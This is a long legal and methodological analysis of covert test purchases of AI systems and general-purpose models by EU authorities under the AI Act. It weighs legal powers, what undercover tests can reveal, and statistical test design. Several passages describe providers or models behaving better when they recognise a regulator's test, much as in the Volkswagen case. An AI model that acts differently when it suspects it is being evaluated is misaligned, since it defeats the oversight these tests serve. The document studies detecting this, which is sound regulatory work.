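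Article 75a(2) also lets a national authority send a request when it has only "reason to suspect" a breach, and it does not list what the request must contain or set a deadline for the answer. The two provisions overlap, and the amendment does not specify how they relate. An authority with strong evidence should use Article 75(2a) to get an answer within four months, while one with only an early suspicion may have to use Article 75a(2).

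The higher standard creates a problem for the Portuguese authority. An undercover purchase would be a good way to gather "sufficient reasons", but making one would be supervising the chatbot, which only the AI Office may do. The authority can still use complaints, press reports and conversations that parents have saved. It can also ask the AI Office for a request under Article 75a(5) to make the purchase, in which case its officials would be acting for the AI Office, the competent body.

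Purchases made before the authority knows who made the model are harder to judge. If the authority reasonably believed that a national body supervised the chatbot, and learned only from the test that the chatbot's provider had also made the model, it could argue that it had acted within its apparent competence and pass the records to the AI Office. Article 75 does not provide for this situation. Once the authority knows who made the model, it should stop testing and hand the case over.

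If the AI Office takes four months to answer, the provider may by then have replaced the model the parents complained about. But the AI Office may use its powers before opening an investigation, so an official could open an account on the day the Portuguese request arrives.

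## Can the Commission test a general-purpose AI model under a cover identity?

The Commission probably cannot test a general-purpose AI model under a false identity. Chapter V of the AI Act sets out the duties of model providers, and the Commission's powers to enforce them do not include acquiring samples under a cover identity. The Commission can probably use a public service without announcing itself. It can also buy a model provider's own chatbot undercover, as an AI system, and learn something about the model from the answers.

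The gap comes from Article 74(1), which extends the word "product" to AI systems but does not mention models. If a travel company connects its booking assistant to another company's model through an API, an authority can covertly test the assistant as a product, but the model behind it is not a product under that article. The AI Act still regulates the model. Under recital 97, companies may place models on the market through an API as well as by download, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Article 88 gives only the Commission the power to enforce Chapter V, so a national authority cannot fill the gap.

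The 2026 amendment did not close the gap. Article 75a(1) gives the AI Office the sampling power only for its tasks under Article 75(1), which all concern AI systems. The adopted text rewrites the rules on supervising systems but leaves Articles 88 to 94 unchanged.

### The Commission's powers over models

| Article | Power or safeguard | Does the provider have to know? |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitoring whether providers comply | The article does not require notice |
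| 90 | Acting on an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts | The article does not require the panel to tell the provider |
| 91 | Requesting documents and information | Yes, the request goes to the provider and states its legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Evaluating a model | Yes, if the Commission requests access from the provider |
| 93 | Requesting measures, up to withdrawal or recall of the model | Yes, the provider has to carry them out |
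| 94 | Procedural rights, such as the right to be heard before a decision | Yes, the provider could not use these rights otherwise |

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it began by sending requests for information later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who did not name the companies that received them.

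Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, but said they concerned safety and security, so one account may have confused the two sets. It also noted that such a request does not establish a breach.

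The accounts also differ on the date and legal force of the requests. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information", while Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

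The title of a request matters because a company may decline to answer a "simple request" about an AI system under Article 75a(3). Article 91 has no category of voluntary requests. Under the consolidated text (European Commission, *Article 91*), the provider "shall supply the information requested", so a request about a model appears to be binding whatever its title.

### How an announced evaluation works

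If the replies are not enough to assess compliance, the Commission may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public safety. In both cases it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board.

If the Commission needs access from the provider to test, for example, whether a model can give useful help with a cyberattack, it follows *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the kind of access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for an API connection, the source code, the weights, or the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while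 using it. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, and the provider must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation.

This reveals far more than any customer account could, but the provider knows who is testing. Article 2(3) of the implementing regulation addresses part of that problem. The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. The provider then cannot study the test questions and prepare better answers for the next round. But it still knows which connection belongs to the Commission and could treat it differently.

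The obvious check is to send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. Differences would not prove cheating, because a model's answers often vary and the public service may have extra filters. But a large and consistent difference would need explaining, as the road-test results did in the Volkswagen case. The check works only if the provider does not recognise the customer account, so the Commission has a practical reason to want some form of unannounced access.

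The Commission's plans so far rely on cooperation with providers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, says the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Office may have too few staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report by Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising models by 2030.

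### Could the Commission test a model without telling the provider?

A provider that objected to an unannounced test would first point to the list of powers. Recital 164 (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 164*) lets the AI Office investigate possible infringements "in accordance with the powers provided for in this Regulation", and its examples are requests for information, evaluations and requests for measures. The word "including" shows that the list is not complete, but a recital cannot add a power that the articles lack.

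Article 94 gives the provider a better argument that the Commission cannot test models under a cover identity. It takes the procedural rights of model providers from Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. The legislators therefore drew on that regulation when they wrote the rules on models, but they did not borrow Article 14, which contains the investigative powers. In 2026 they gave the AI Office the powers in Article 14(4) for systems and again left models out. This second omission is weaker evidence, because that part of the amendment was about supervising systems.

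The provider could also rely on the general principle that any intervention by public authorities in private activities must have a legal basis. The Court of Justice held this in *Hoechst* (1989), a case about Commission inspections at a chemical company. A public body therefore needs a rule that allows it to give a web shop an invented name, just as the Swedish food inspectors needed one, even though an ordinary person who did the same would risk little more than a cancelled order.

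The Commission can reply that it has a legal basis for examining models, even if it has none for concealing its identity when it does so. Under recital 162, reproduced on SpringLex, the AI Office should be able to carry out "all necessary actions" to monitor how model providers apply the Act, and to open investigations on its own initiative after such monitoring. The Office could hardly monitor models if it had to warn the provider before trying one. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission use its powers over models before it opens formal proceedings.

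The wording of Article 92 also helps the Commission. The duty to state a legal basis, purpose and reasons applies to a "request for access", not to the evaluation itself. Under Article 92(3), the Commission "may" request access but does not have to. If a model is already on sale through a public API, the Commission can send it prompts without requesting anything from the provider, so it would not have to state those details. It would still have to consult the Board and meet the other conditions for an evaluation.

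The safeguards in Article 92 make most sense for compelled access, where the provider must open its internal systems or face a fine. A provider would call a purchase under a cover identity a way around those safeguards, but an official who pays the list price for an API key compels nobody. This argument would not extend to outside experts whom the Commission appoints to run the evaluation, because providers may submit objections about the experts' independence under Article 3(5) of the implementing regulation, and they can do that only if they know who the experts are.

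The text therefore gives reasonable support for using a public service unannounced, but not for doing so under a false identity. The EU legislators expressly mentioned a "cover identity" when they gave that power to consumer authorities in 2017 and to product authorities in 2019. It would be odd if a general duty to monitor included the same power without mentioning it or setting conditions.

### Silence and false statements

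In practice the difference depends on what the sign-up page asks. Imagine an AI Office official who wants to test a model through its API:

- The service asks for a name and an e-mail address. She gives her own name and a private address, and does not mention her employer. She has told the provider nothing false.
- The form has an optional field for an organisation, and she leaves it empty. This is probably acceptable too, although the provider may assume that she is a hobbyist.
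- The form requires her to name her organisation and describe her project. She invents a small software firm. She now needs a power to use a cover identity, and Chapter V does not contain one.
- The provider asks for an identity document before it opens its most capable model. She can use her own, but a forged one is out of the question.

The official's own name may reveal her role, since the provider can search for her public profile. A colleague whose work is less visible might open the account instead. If the provider's terms forbid evaluation by public authorities, or require business customers to identify themselves, staying silent about her role could amount to a misrepresentation, and she should stop and use Article 92.

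The Commission would rarely need a cover identity to test a downloadable model, because anyone can usually obtain the file and run tests that the provider can't see. A cover identity would help only if the provider released the weights to selected applicants.

The Commission can also learn from a model's existing customers. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a channel, published on 31 July 2026, for companies that build products on another company's model. These companies use the API every day and can attach their own records to a complaint. Two of the AI Office's three channels require complainants to give their names, which may deter a small firm that depends on the model maker. However, the Commission should not recruit a company to ask its test questions, because it would then be using that company's account to conceal its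 own test.

### Testing the model through the provider's chatbot

If access to a hosted system counts as a sample, the AI Office can test a model maker's own chatbot undercover. Suppose an official subscribes under a cover name to check whether the chatbot tells users that it is a machine, and during the test it also gives her detailed instructions for breaking into a hospital's computer network. The disclosure check concerns the chatbot as an AI system, but the hacking instructions may also concern the model, because providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce such risks.

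She learns more about the model from a harmful answer than from a refusal. Once she has ruled out that the chatbot copied the instructions from a web page, she knows that the model can write them and that no safeguard stopped it. A refusal may come from a separate filter that a company using the same model through the API does not have, so good behaviour by the chatbot is weak evidence that the model is safe.

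The tester may not know which model answered, because a provider can run several models behind one chatbot and choose between them according to the question. The model's identity matters legally as well as scientifically, since models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025 have a transitional period, as Arab 48 explains. The AI Office can find out afterwards which model answered by ordering the provider, under Article 75a(6), to explain its system.

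An official learns little from chatting with a model about whether its provider meets many of the duties under Chapter V, such as keeping technical documentation, informing the companies that build on the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. But she can compare the chatbot's behaviour with what the provider has written about the model. If the documentation says the model refuses requests for attack instructions, the Commission can ask a precise question about the hospital answer under Article 91.

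Article 75a(8) allows this use. It requires only that the information be used for the purpose of the AI Act, which includes Chapter V. It does not limit use to the case for which the Office collected the information, or to cases about AI systems.

The provider's best objection would be that the AI Office bought access to the chatbot only to test the model. Article 75a(1) gives the Office the sampling power for supervising systems, and the EU courts can annul a decision if an institution used a power for a purpose other than the one for which it was given. If every question in the test plan were about the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and none about a duty that applies to the chatbot, the purchase would look like a pretext. The Office would be much safer if it had a real question about the chatbot, wrote it down before the purchase, and came across the evidence on the model while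 answering it.

The provider might also accuse the AI Office of circumvention under recital 33. That argument is weaker, because the recital protects the limits that the 2026 amendment placed on the Office's powers over systems, whereas Article 92 predates that amendment and concerns models.

Chatbot test results, even if lawfully obtained, cannot replace an evaluation in every respect. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures against a systemic risk where an evaluation "in accordance with Article 92" has raised serious and substantiated concern. A chatbot test under point (j) is not such an evaluation, so the Commission would have to carry one out before requesting those measures. Article 93 does not set this condition for requests that a provider comply with its basic duties, or restrict or recall the model. In an emergency, the implementing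 regulation also allows interim measures on a prima facie finding of an infringement, and the records of a chatbot test could contribute to that finding.

### Is a developer playground a system or a model?

A playground is a web page where developers try out a model before writing software for it. They can type prompts, replace the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and adjust how much the answers vary. A playground often adds less to the model than the consumer chatbot does, so it would be the most informative place for an undercover test, if the AI Office may treat it as an AI system.

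Recital 97 suggests that a playground may be an AI system, because it says that a model becomes a system when further components, such as a user interface, are added. A playground has a user interface. It also fits the definition of an AI system, since it takes a prompt and generates an answer. The provider could say that the page only showcases the API and that developers come for the model, but the company's reason for building the page does not change what a visitor uses. The playground is therefore more likely a system. The provider's objection about pretext would still be stronger here than with the chatbot, because the official would have fewer questions that concern only the system.

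A bare API is closer to a model, since recital 97 names APIs as a way of placing models on the market. But many APIs now do more than return a model's replies. If the provider's service also searches the web, stores files and runs code for the customer, it has added several components, and the lack of a user interface seems a poor reason to treat the whole package as a model. The Act does not specify how many added components make the package more than a model. An official who relied on this argument to buy API access under a false name would be taking a considerable legal risk.

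Agent tools are easier to classify. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits files on a developer's computer and runs commands, while a model on the provider's servers decides what to do next. The program that carries out those decisions does much more than provide an interface. The new Annex XIV, which lists types of AI systems for the purpose of approving testing bodies, includes "Agentic AI". This shows that the legislators thought of agents as systems, although the list does not determine the scope of the sampling power. The European Commission has described its view of how to regulate agents as "only preliminary" and has put out a tender that includes evaluating their safety and security.

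The AI Office could thus buy a model maker's coding agent under a cover identity and watch how it behaves in a test project. But it could not use the same cover to buy plain API access to the agent's underlying model, even if the company sold both on the same page.

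## Which breaches of the AI Act could an undercover purchase reveal?

An undercover purchase can reveal breaches that are visible in what the customer receives, such as a chatbot that passes for a human or a generated picture without the required marking. It can give partial evidence about the accuracy of a hiring tool. It reveals almost nothing about how the provider chose its training data or managed risks, because customers never see that work.

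An official also cannot find a breach of a duty that does not apply yet. The European Union changed several of the start dates in the 2026 amendment.

| Duty or ban | What an ordinary customer can observe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) | Nearly everything | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content (Article 50(2)) | Whether a file carries a mark, if the tester can read it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
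| The original bans, such as emotion recognition at work (Article 5) | Some features and outputs, but rarely the methods behind them | 2 February 2025 |
| The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | The outputs, but not all the safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
| Instructions, accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems (Articles 13 and 15) | The instructions and the results | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
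| Logs of high-risk systems (Article 12) | Only the logs that the customer can open | The same dates |
| Risk management, training data and technical documentation of high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 11) | Nothing directly | The same dates |

For high-risk systems, the 2027 date covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. The 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

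Both December 2026 deadlines took effect as planned. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for large companies at the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned system, and the higher of €15 million and 3% for missing marks. A customer can see some of the breaches that carry the heaviest fines.

### Disclosure and marking

Under Article 50(1), a provider must design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. An official can test this with little expertise by opening the chat, saving the first screen and looking for a notice.

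The provider is more likely to dispute whether it was obvious that the customer was dealing with an AI system than to dispute what the screen showed. In its summary of the draft guidelines of May 2026, the law firm Covington lists chatbots in online helpdesks and avatars in immersive environments as cases where this may not be obvious. The Commission has since published final guidelines. The official should record anything that suggests a human, such as a first name or a photograph of an employee. She should also continue past the first screen, because a notice at sign-up does little good if the chatbot later claims to be a person.

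AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, can also interact with people who are not their users. According to Covington, under the draft guidelines an agent was expected to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is likely to interact with a human, if the provider cannot reliably tell when that will happen. An official could have an agent write to a colleague about a hotel booking, and the colleague would check whether the message disclosed that an AI wrote it.

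Marking is harder to check. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, which a customer may not be able to see. The official can look for data attached to the file, but detecting a watermark hidden in the picture itself may require the provider's detector. Finding no mark with ordinary software therefore does not prove that there is none. She can use the provider's detector if it is public. Otherwise she has to ask the provider, so she should finish her other covert tests first.

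The marks must also be robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The inspector can crop or compress a picture and check whether the mark survives, but she cannot tell from outside whether a better method was feasible at a reasonable cost. She should generate a new picture for the test, because brightening a holiday photograph may fall under the exception for standard editing, in which case the provider would not have to mark the result.

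Deployers have some transparency duties too, such as labelling deepfakes. An official who sees an unlabelled deepfake in an advertisement already has her evidence and doesn't need to buy anything.

### The older bans

Some breaches of the original bans in Article 5 are easier for a customer to spot than others. A company that buys call-centre software can see whether the dashboard rates each employee's mood. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, with few exceptions, so a screenshot of such ratings would be useful evidence.

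The ban on manipulative techniques is harder to test. If a companion chatbot sends pleading messages when an undercover official tries to cancel, she can save them, but the ban applies only if the technique also distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Her own session cannot establish that, so she would need complaints from real users or research on how such messages affect people.

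Some of the Act's bans concern how the provider built the system. For example, the Act bans building a face-search database by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet. A customer of a face-search service can see that it recognises a volunteer from a snapshot, but not whether the provider built its database this way.

### Does an image tool have adequate safeguards?

Suppose an image tool lets subscribers upload a photograph and describe the changes they want. The company does not advertise nude pictures and its terms forbid them, but people complain that others have used the tool to make nude pictures of them.

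The breach would be easier to prove if the company had advertised the tool as a way to undress people. Article 5(1a) covers a system whose intended purpose is to generate non-consensual intimate images, and the Act's definition of intended purpose, in Osborne Clarke's copy, includes uses specified in promotional material. The official would save the advertisement and check whether the tool obtained the consent of the person in the photograph. Under Recital 12, a tool intended for intimate images should have a reliable way of obtaining that consent.

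For a general image tool, the authority must also show that the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, without significant technical modification. It must further show that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent such images and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

A test purchase hardly needs to show that this misuse was foreseeable. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, describe the "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes on the platform X after the chatbot Grok gained picture editing in late December 2025. Since then, no company that offers photo editing can plausibly claim that it did not expect anyone to try making them. Terms of use that forbid such images are a weak defence, because the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse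 as use outside the intended purpose that human behaviour makes likely.

The official has to repeat the test to show that the outcome is reproducible. One prohibited picture shows that the tool can produce such images, but the company can call it a fluke. It can't plausibly say that if 45 of 50 attempts, made in new sessions and on different days, produce a prohibited picture. If only 1 of the 50 does, the official needs more attempts to find out whether the lapse recurs, and how many depends on how precise an answer the authority wants.

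Repetition also matters for judging the safeguards. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. That likelihood can only be estimated from all of many attempts, so the official must save the refusals too. The recital does not give an acceptable failure rate. The company will rely on "sufficiently reduce", while the authority will point out that the article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images. The number of users should also count, because a tool that fails once in a thousand attempts and receives a million such requests a month would still produce about 1,000 images a month.

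The official can get some idea of the state of the art by testing competing tools in the same way. If three of them refuse nearly every time, the company will find it hard to argue that nothing better was possible.

The undercover buyer should use the tool as a customer could. Recital 12 covers foreseeable ways around the safeguards, so she may reword a request that the tool refused, although a court may ask whether she incited the result. If she retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, she has probably made a significant technical modification, and the result is weak evidence about the product as supplied. Downloadable image generators are not exempt, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes systems that fall under Article 5 or 50. But under the recital, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, presumably because a provider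 cannot repair copies on other people's computers.

The duty to correct misuse needs a separate test. After the main tests, the official can report one of the pictures through the tool's complaint form, as any user could, and repeat the test a few weeks later. If the company blocks her account during the tests, she should record that in its favour, because recital 12 lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard.

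The ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It does not cover a picture that puts someone in swimwear without revealing intimate parts, or one in which the body is cartoonish. A picture with a realistic body is still covered if the background is absurd.

### Whose photograph can the official use?

An inspector testing a tool that generates intimate images should not use a stranger's photo. The Act bans using an AI system to generate non-consensual intimate images, and an authority that runs a tool under its own responsibility fits the definition of a deployer. Recital 13 expressly protects evaluators who test for child sexual abuse material, but the amendment contains no equivalent for intimate images of adults.

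Using an adult volunteer solves most of the problem, because the resulting pictures are consensual if she explicitly consents to the specific test. Her consent should also cover storing the pictures as evidence and showing them to the company or a court.

The authority does not have to claim that the picture itself was illegal, because it is using the picture to test the tool's safeguards. If the company objects that a picture made with consent cannot prove a breach, the authority can reply that a tool that never asked about consent would have treated a stranger's photograph the same way. An artificial face would protect the volunteer's privacy better, but it would weaken the test, because the ban concerns identifiable people.

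The ban on placing such systems on the market probably also covers tools that were on sale before 2 December 2026. A company selling one might argue that the ban comes too late for it, since the Act defines placing on the market as the first making available. But the amendment gave older systems extra time for marking and no exemption from the new bans, and Article 111(2) expressly keeps Article 5 out of the grace period for high-risk systems. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may clarify this point and the standard for safeguards.

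### Child sexual abuse material

Officials cannot test for child sexual abuse material in the same way, because nobody can consent to it on a child's behalf and making or possessing it is a serious crime.

The AI Act's ban does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the law permits the person's conduct. Recital 13 gives examples, including conduct by authorities that investigate crime and the "legitimate use" of an AI system to evaluate whether it complies with the ban.

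But the defence has to come from national law. A recital cannot create one, and under recital 15 the new bans do not prevent prosecution under criminal law. A country may allow its police to handle such material without allowing a communications regulator that checks AI systems to do the same. The power to make test purchases covers how an authority acquires a product, so it does not permit the regulator to produce illegal images with it.

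Before beginning such tests, a market surveillance authority should therefore establish who may carry them out under national criminal law and agree with the police or prosecutors on how to handle anything the system generates. The AI Office has the same problem, even though it needs no national law to make the purchase. If the law is unclear, the authority can leave the tests to a body that has permission, or use its non-covert powers to request details of the provider's safeguards and its records of complaints. Tests with a consenting adult's photograph offer only weak evidence of how the system handles material involving children, because the provider may use separate filters for it.

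### What a buyer can learn about a high-risk system

From 2 December 2027, the provider of a hiring tool must supply instructions that state the tool's intended purpose, level of accuracy and known limits. An undercover buyer can check for these as soon as she has access. If the instructions give no accuracy figure, she has found a likely breach without running a test.

If the provider states an accuracy figure, the inspector can compare it with her own results. Suppose the provider claims that its recruitment tool correctly identifies required qualifications in 95% of applications. She could submit 200 applications whose contents she knows and count the errors. A claim that the tool finds "the best candidate" is much harder to check, because experienced recruiters disagree about who that is.

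To test robustness, a buyer can submit the same CV in a different layout or with a few spelling mistakes. A large fall in the ranking would suggest that the tool reacts to irrelevant details, but would not show whether the cause was poor training data or a fault in the program that reads the file. The buyer can also see whether the screen lets a recruiter override a ranking, which is relevant to the rules on human oversight.

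In early 2028 the official may not know whether these duties apply to the tool she has bought, because older systems have a grace period unless their design has changed significantly. As a customer, she may notice a new menu, but she cannot see whether the ranking method has changed. The authority will usually need the provider's version history before it can call a poor result a breach.

### Buying a tool that is sold only to businesses

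An ordinary person can subscribe to a chatbot in minutes, but a company that sells hiring software may want to speak to the buyer first. It may ask for a company registration number and look up the firm's website. The official then needs a company that passes these checks, and national law determines whether she may create or borrow one.

The contract can also cause problems. A supplier may require a one-year subscription, which an authority with a small budget will hesitate to buy for a week of tests. The supplier may also forbid customers to publish test results, and a signature on behalf of a fictitious company may be invalid or even unlawful.

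The hardest part may be supplying the data. A hiring tool needs job advertisements and applications, and it may work properly only when connected to an employer's personnel system. The official must not advertise a fake job to collect CVs, because applicants would waste their time and hand over personal data under false pretences. She can write fictional CVs or use those of volunteers, with the names and some details changed. But a firm that receives 80 applications on its first morning and never hires anyone would look odd.

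The sales process can be worth testing because a system's intended purpose, which helps determine whether it is high-risk, depends partly on sales materials and statements. If the written documentation describes a product as a simple filing aid but a salesperson promises that it will choose whom to interview, a prospective buyer learns of an intended use that the official file would not show. She may be able to learn this from a demonstration, before signing a contract.

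If she needs to test the tool itself, it may be easier to find an employer that already uses it. With the employer's consent, officials could test the tool where it is installed, as they might test a large industrial machine. They would have a genuine contract and realistic data, and wouldn't need a cover identity. The authority would still need a lawful basis for using any real applicant's data, and an employer that depends on the supplier may be reluctant to help.

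Authorities have time to work this out for most hiring tools before the high-risk duties apply, but the ban on emotion recognition already covers software for managing staff.

### What disclosed access adds

By asking the provider openly, authorities can obtain much of what a customer cannot see. Article 74(12), as consolidated in the European Commission's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, requires providers to give authorities full access to the documentation of high-risk systems and to the data used for training, validation and testing. Authorities may request only what is relevant and necessary to their task, and they must keep it confidential.

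The provider's training data and documentation complement a covert test. If older applicants rank lower in the official's tests, the training data may turn out to come from a company that mostly hired people under 35. The documentation may also show that the provider found the problem and released the tool anyway, which no customer could have discovered.

Under Article 74(13), the authority can access source code only after it has exhausted tests based on the provider's own material or found them insufficient. A covert test does not meet this condition by itself, because it does not use that material. But if the authority cannot explain the results of a covert test from the documentation, it has good reason to say that the documentation is insufficient.

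Neither paragraph helps with the image tool, which is probably not high-risk. The authority would instead use the general power to require documents and technical information. If the AI Office is the supervisor, it would use its power to order access and explanations. Either could ask which filters were active on the days of the tests, how often they failed in the company's own checks and what the company did about earlier complaints. The answers would show whether the official got the pictures because a safeguard was missing or because one that usually works had failed.

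For high-risk systems, Article 74(12) and (13) may be of little use until December 2027. The rules in Chapter III, Section 1 that classify a system as high-risk do not apply before then, so a provider could argue that these two paragraphs do not yet cover any system. Until that date, an authority that wants to find out how a hiring tool produces its results can more safely rely on its general power to require documents.

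## How would an undercover test be run, and could the provider recognise it?

To test a chatbot undercover, an official sends it prepared questions from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts and counts the failures. She can then compare the result with that from an account in her authority's own name. A clear difference would suggest that the provider treats its regulator better than its customers. But if the model itself behaves better whenever a question looks like a test, both results improve and the comparison does not reveal the Problem.

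### Planning the test

Suppose a companion chatbot tells new users that it is an AI, but some users complain that it later claimed to be a real person. The official could test the complaint like this:

1. She writes down the suspected breach: the chatbot sometimes says it is human when a user asks.
2. She writes the questions and the scoring rules before she sees any answers. The rules settle borderline cases, such as a chatbot that replies "What do you think?"
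3. She opens several accounts that have no connection with one another, all with the same kind of subscription, language and country.
4. She spreads the questions over two weeks.
5. For each question she records the time, the settings, the complete answer and, if the service shows it, the model version.
6. She asks some questions again to see how much the answers vary.
7. She then splits 1,000 new questions at random between undercover accounts and accounts that the provider knows to be the authority's.
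8. Two colleagues score the answers without knowing which account received them.

The official fixes the rules of the test before seeing any answers, because anyone who starts with the answers can find a pattern in them. If an authority checks 20 unrelated points, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm on average even from a compliant chatbot. The official can still explore freely at the start, as long as she tests whatever she finds with new questions.

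*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses how much access auditors need, also treats an audit as a hypothesis test. It argues that black-box access strikes a good balance between protecting trade secrets and privacy, and keeping audits efficient and uniform.

The comparison in step 7 shows whether the authority can trust its results when the provider knows that the authority is testing. The authority doesn't need the comparison to prove the breach if the chatbot tells undercover customers that it is human, whatever it tells the regulator.

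Step 7 may also alert the provider, because the official will use accounts in the authority's name to ask whether the chatbot is human. She should therefore collect evidence of the breach first, using only undercover accounts, and run the comparison afterwards with both kinds of account active on the same days. If the provider corrects the chatbot during the comparison, she may lose the comparison but will still have the evidence.

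### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot's answers vary because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random, according to those probabilities. The probabilities also fluctuate slightly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that the provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and that the other requests in the batch affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. One odd answer therefore proves very little about how the provider treats the account that received it.

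Some chatbots remember earlier conversations and personalise their answers, so an account whose user has spent a week describing her loneliness may get warmer and less careful answers than a new one. To keep the comparison fair, the official should give both kinds of account a similar history.

In a staged release, a provider gives a new version to a small share of customers before everyone else. If 10% of accounts have the new version and the official compares one undercover account with one open account, there is an 18% chance that they are on different versions. She could then mistake an ordinary release for special treatment. With ten or more accounts of each kind, the two groups are more likely to have a similar mix of versions, though some imbalance may remain.

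Unannounced updates can distort the comparison if its two halves take place at different times. Chauvin and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 API endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model). They tracked the returned probabilities and found 37 suspected unannounced changes. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 concerned models with published weights.

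The changes remain suspected because no provider confirmed them. Two of the providers the researchers contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. If all the suspected changes were real, each endpoint changed an average of 0.86 times per year, which implies a chance of about 3% that a change would occur during a two-week test. The risk is probably higher with a consumer chatbot, whose provider usually doesn't promise to keep the version fixed.

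The official can monitor for updates while she tests. The probability method costs only about $0.14 a year for hourly checks, but just 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary numbers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the answers, costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives and worked on 131 endpoints. According to the same paper, the chatbot Grok on X ran on altered standing instructions three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or faulty updates. An official who had tested Grok just before and just after such an incident would have seen a real difference that her testing had not caused.

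### How many questions and how many accounts?

Suppose the open accounts fail on 10 of 500 questions, or 2%, and the undercover accounts fail on 40 of 500, or 8%. A two-proportion test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if both kinds of account really had the same failure rate. The best estimate of that shared rate is 50 failures in 1,000 questions, or 5%. The standard error, which measures how far the gap typically strays by chance, is then

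√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0138.

Dividing the observed gap of 0.06 by 0.0138 gives a z value of about 4.35. Chance alone would produce a value that far from zero less than once in 50,000 tests. Researchers commonly use a threshold of 1.96, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about once in 20 tests.

But this calculation assumes that the 500 answers are independent. Answers within one account tend to resemble each other, because the account has one history and perhaps one version of the model. The intra-account correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance and is 0 when answers in the same account are no more alike than any others. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of questions per account. With 50 questions per account and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 500 answers then carry as much information as 500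 / 3.45 ≈ 145 independent ones, and z falls to about 2.3.

The same number of questions gives stronger evidence if the official spreads them over more accounts:

| Accounts of each kind | Questions per account | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 4.35 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.45 | 345 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.45 | 145 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 100 | 5.95 | 84 | 1.78 |

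With five accounts of each kind, a fourfold difference in failure rates is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. Even with ten of each, the test will miss a difference between true rates of 2% and 8% about a third of the time, and the evidence is weaker still if the calculation allows for the small number of accounts. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, so the official should estimate it from a pilot before deciding how many accounts to open.

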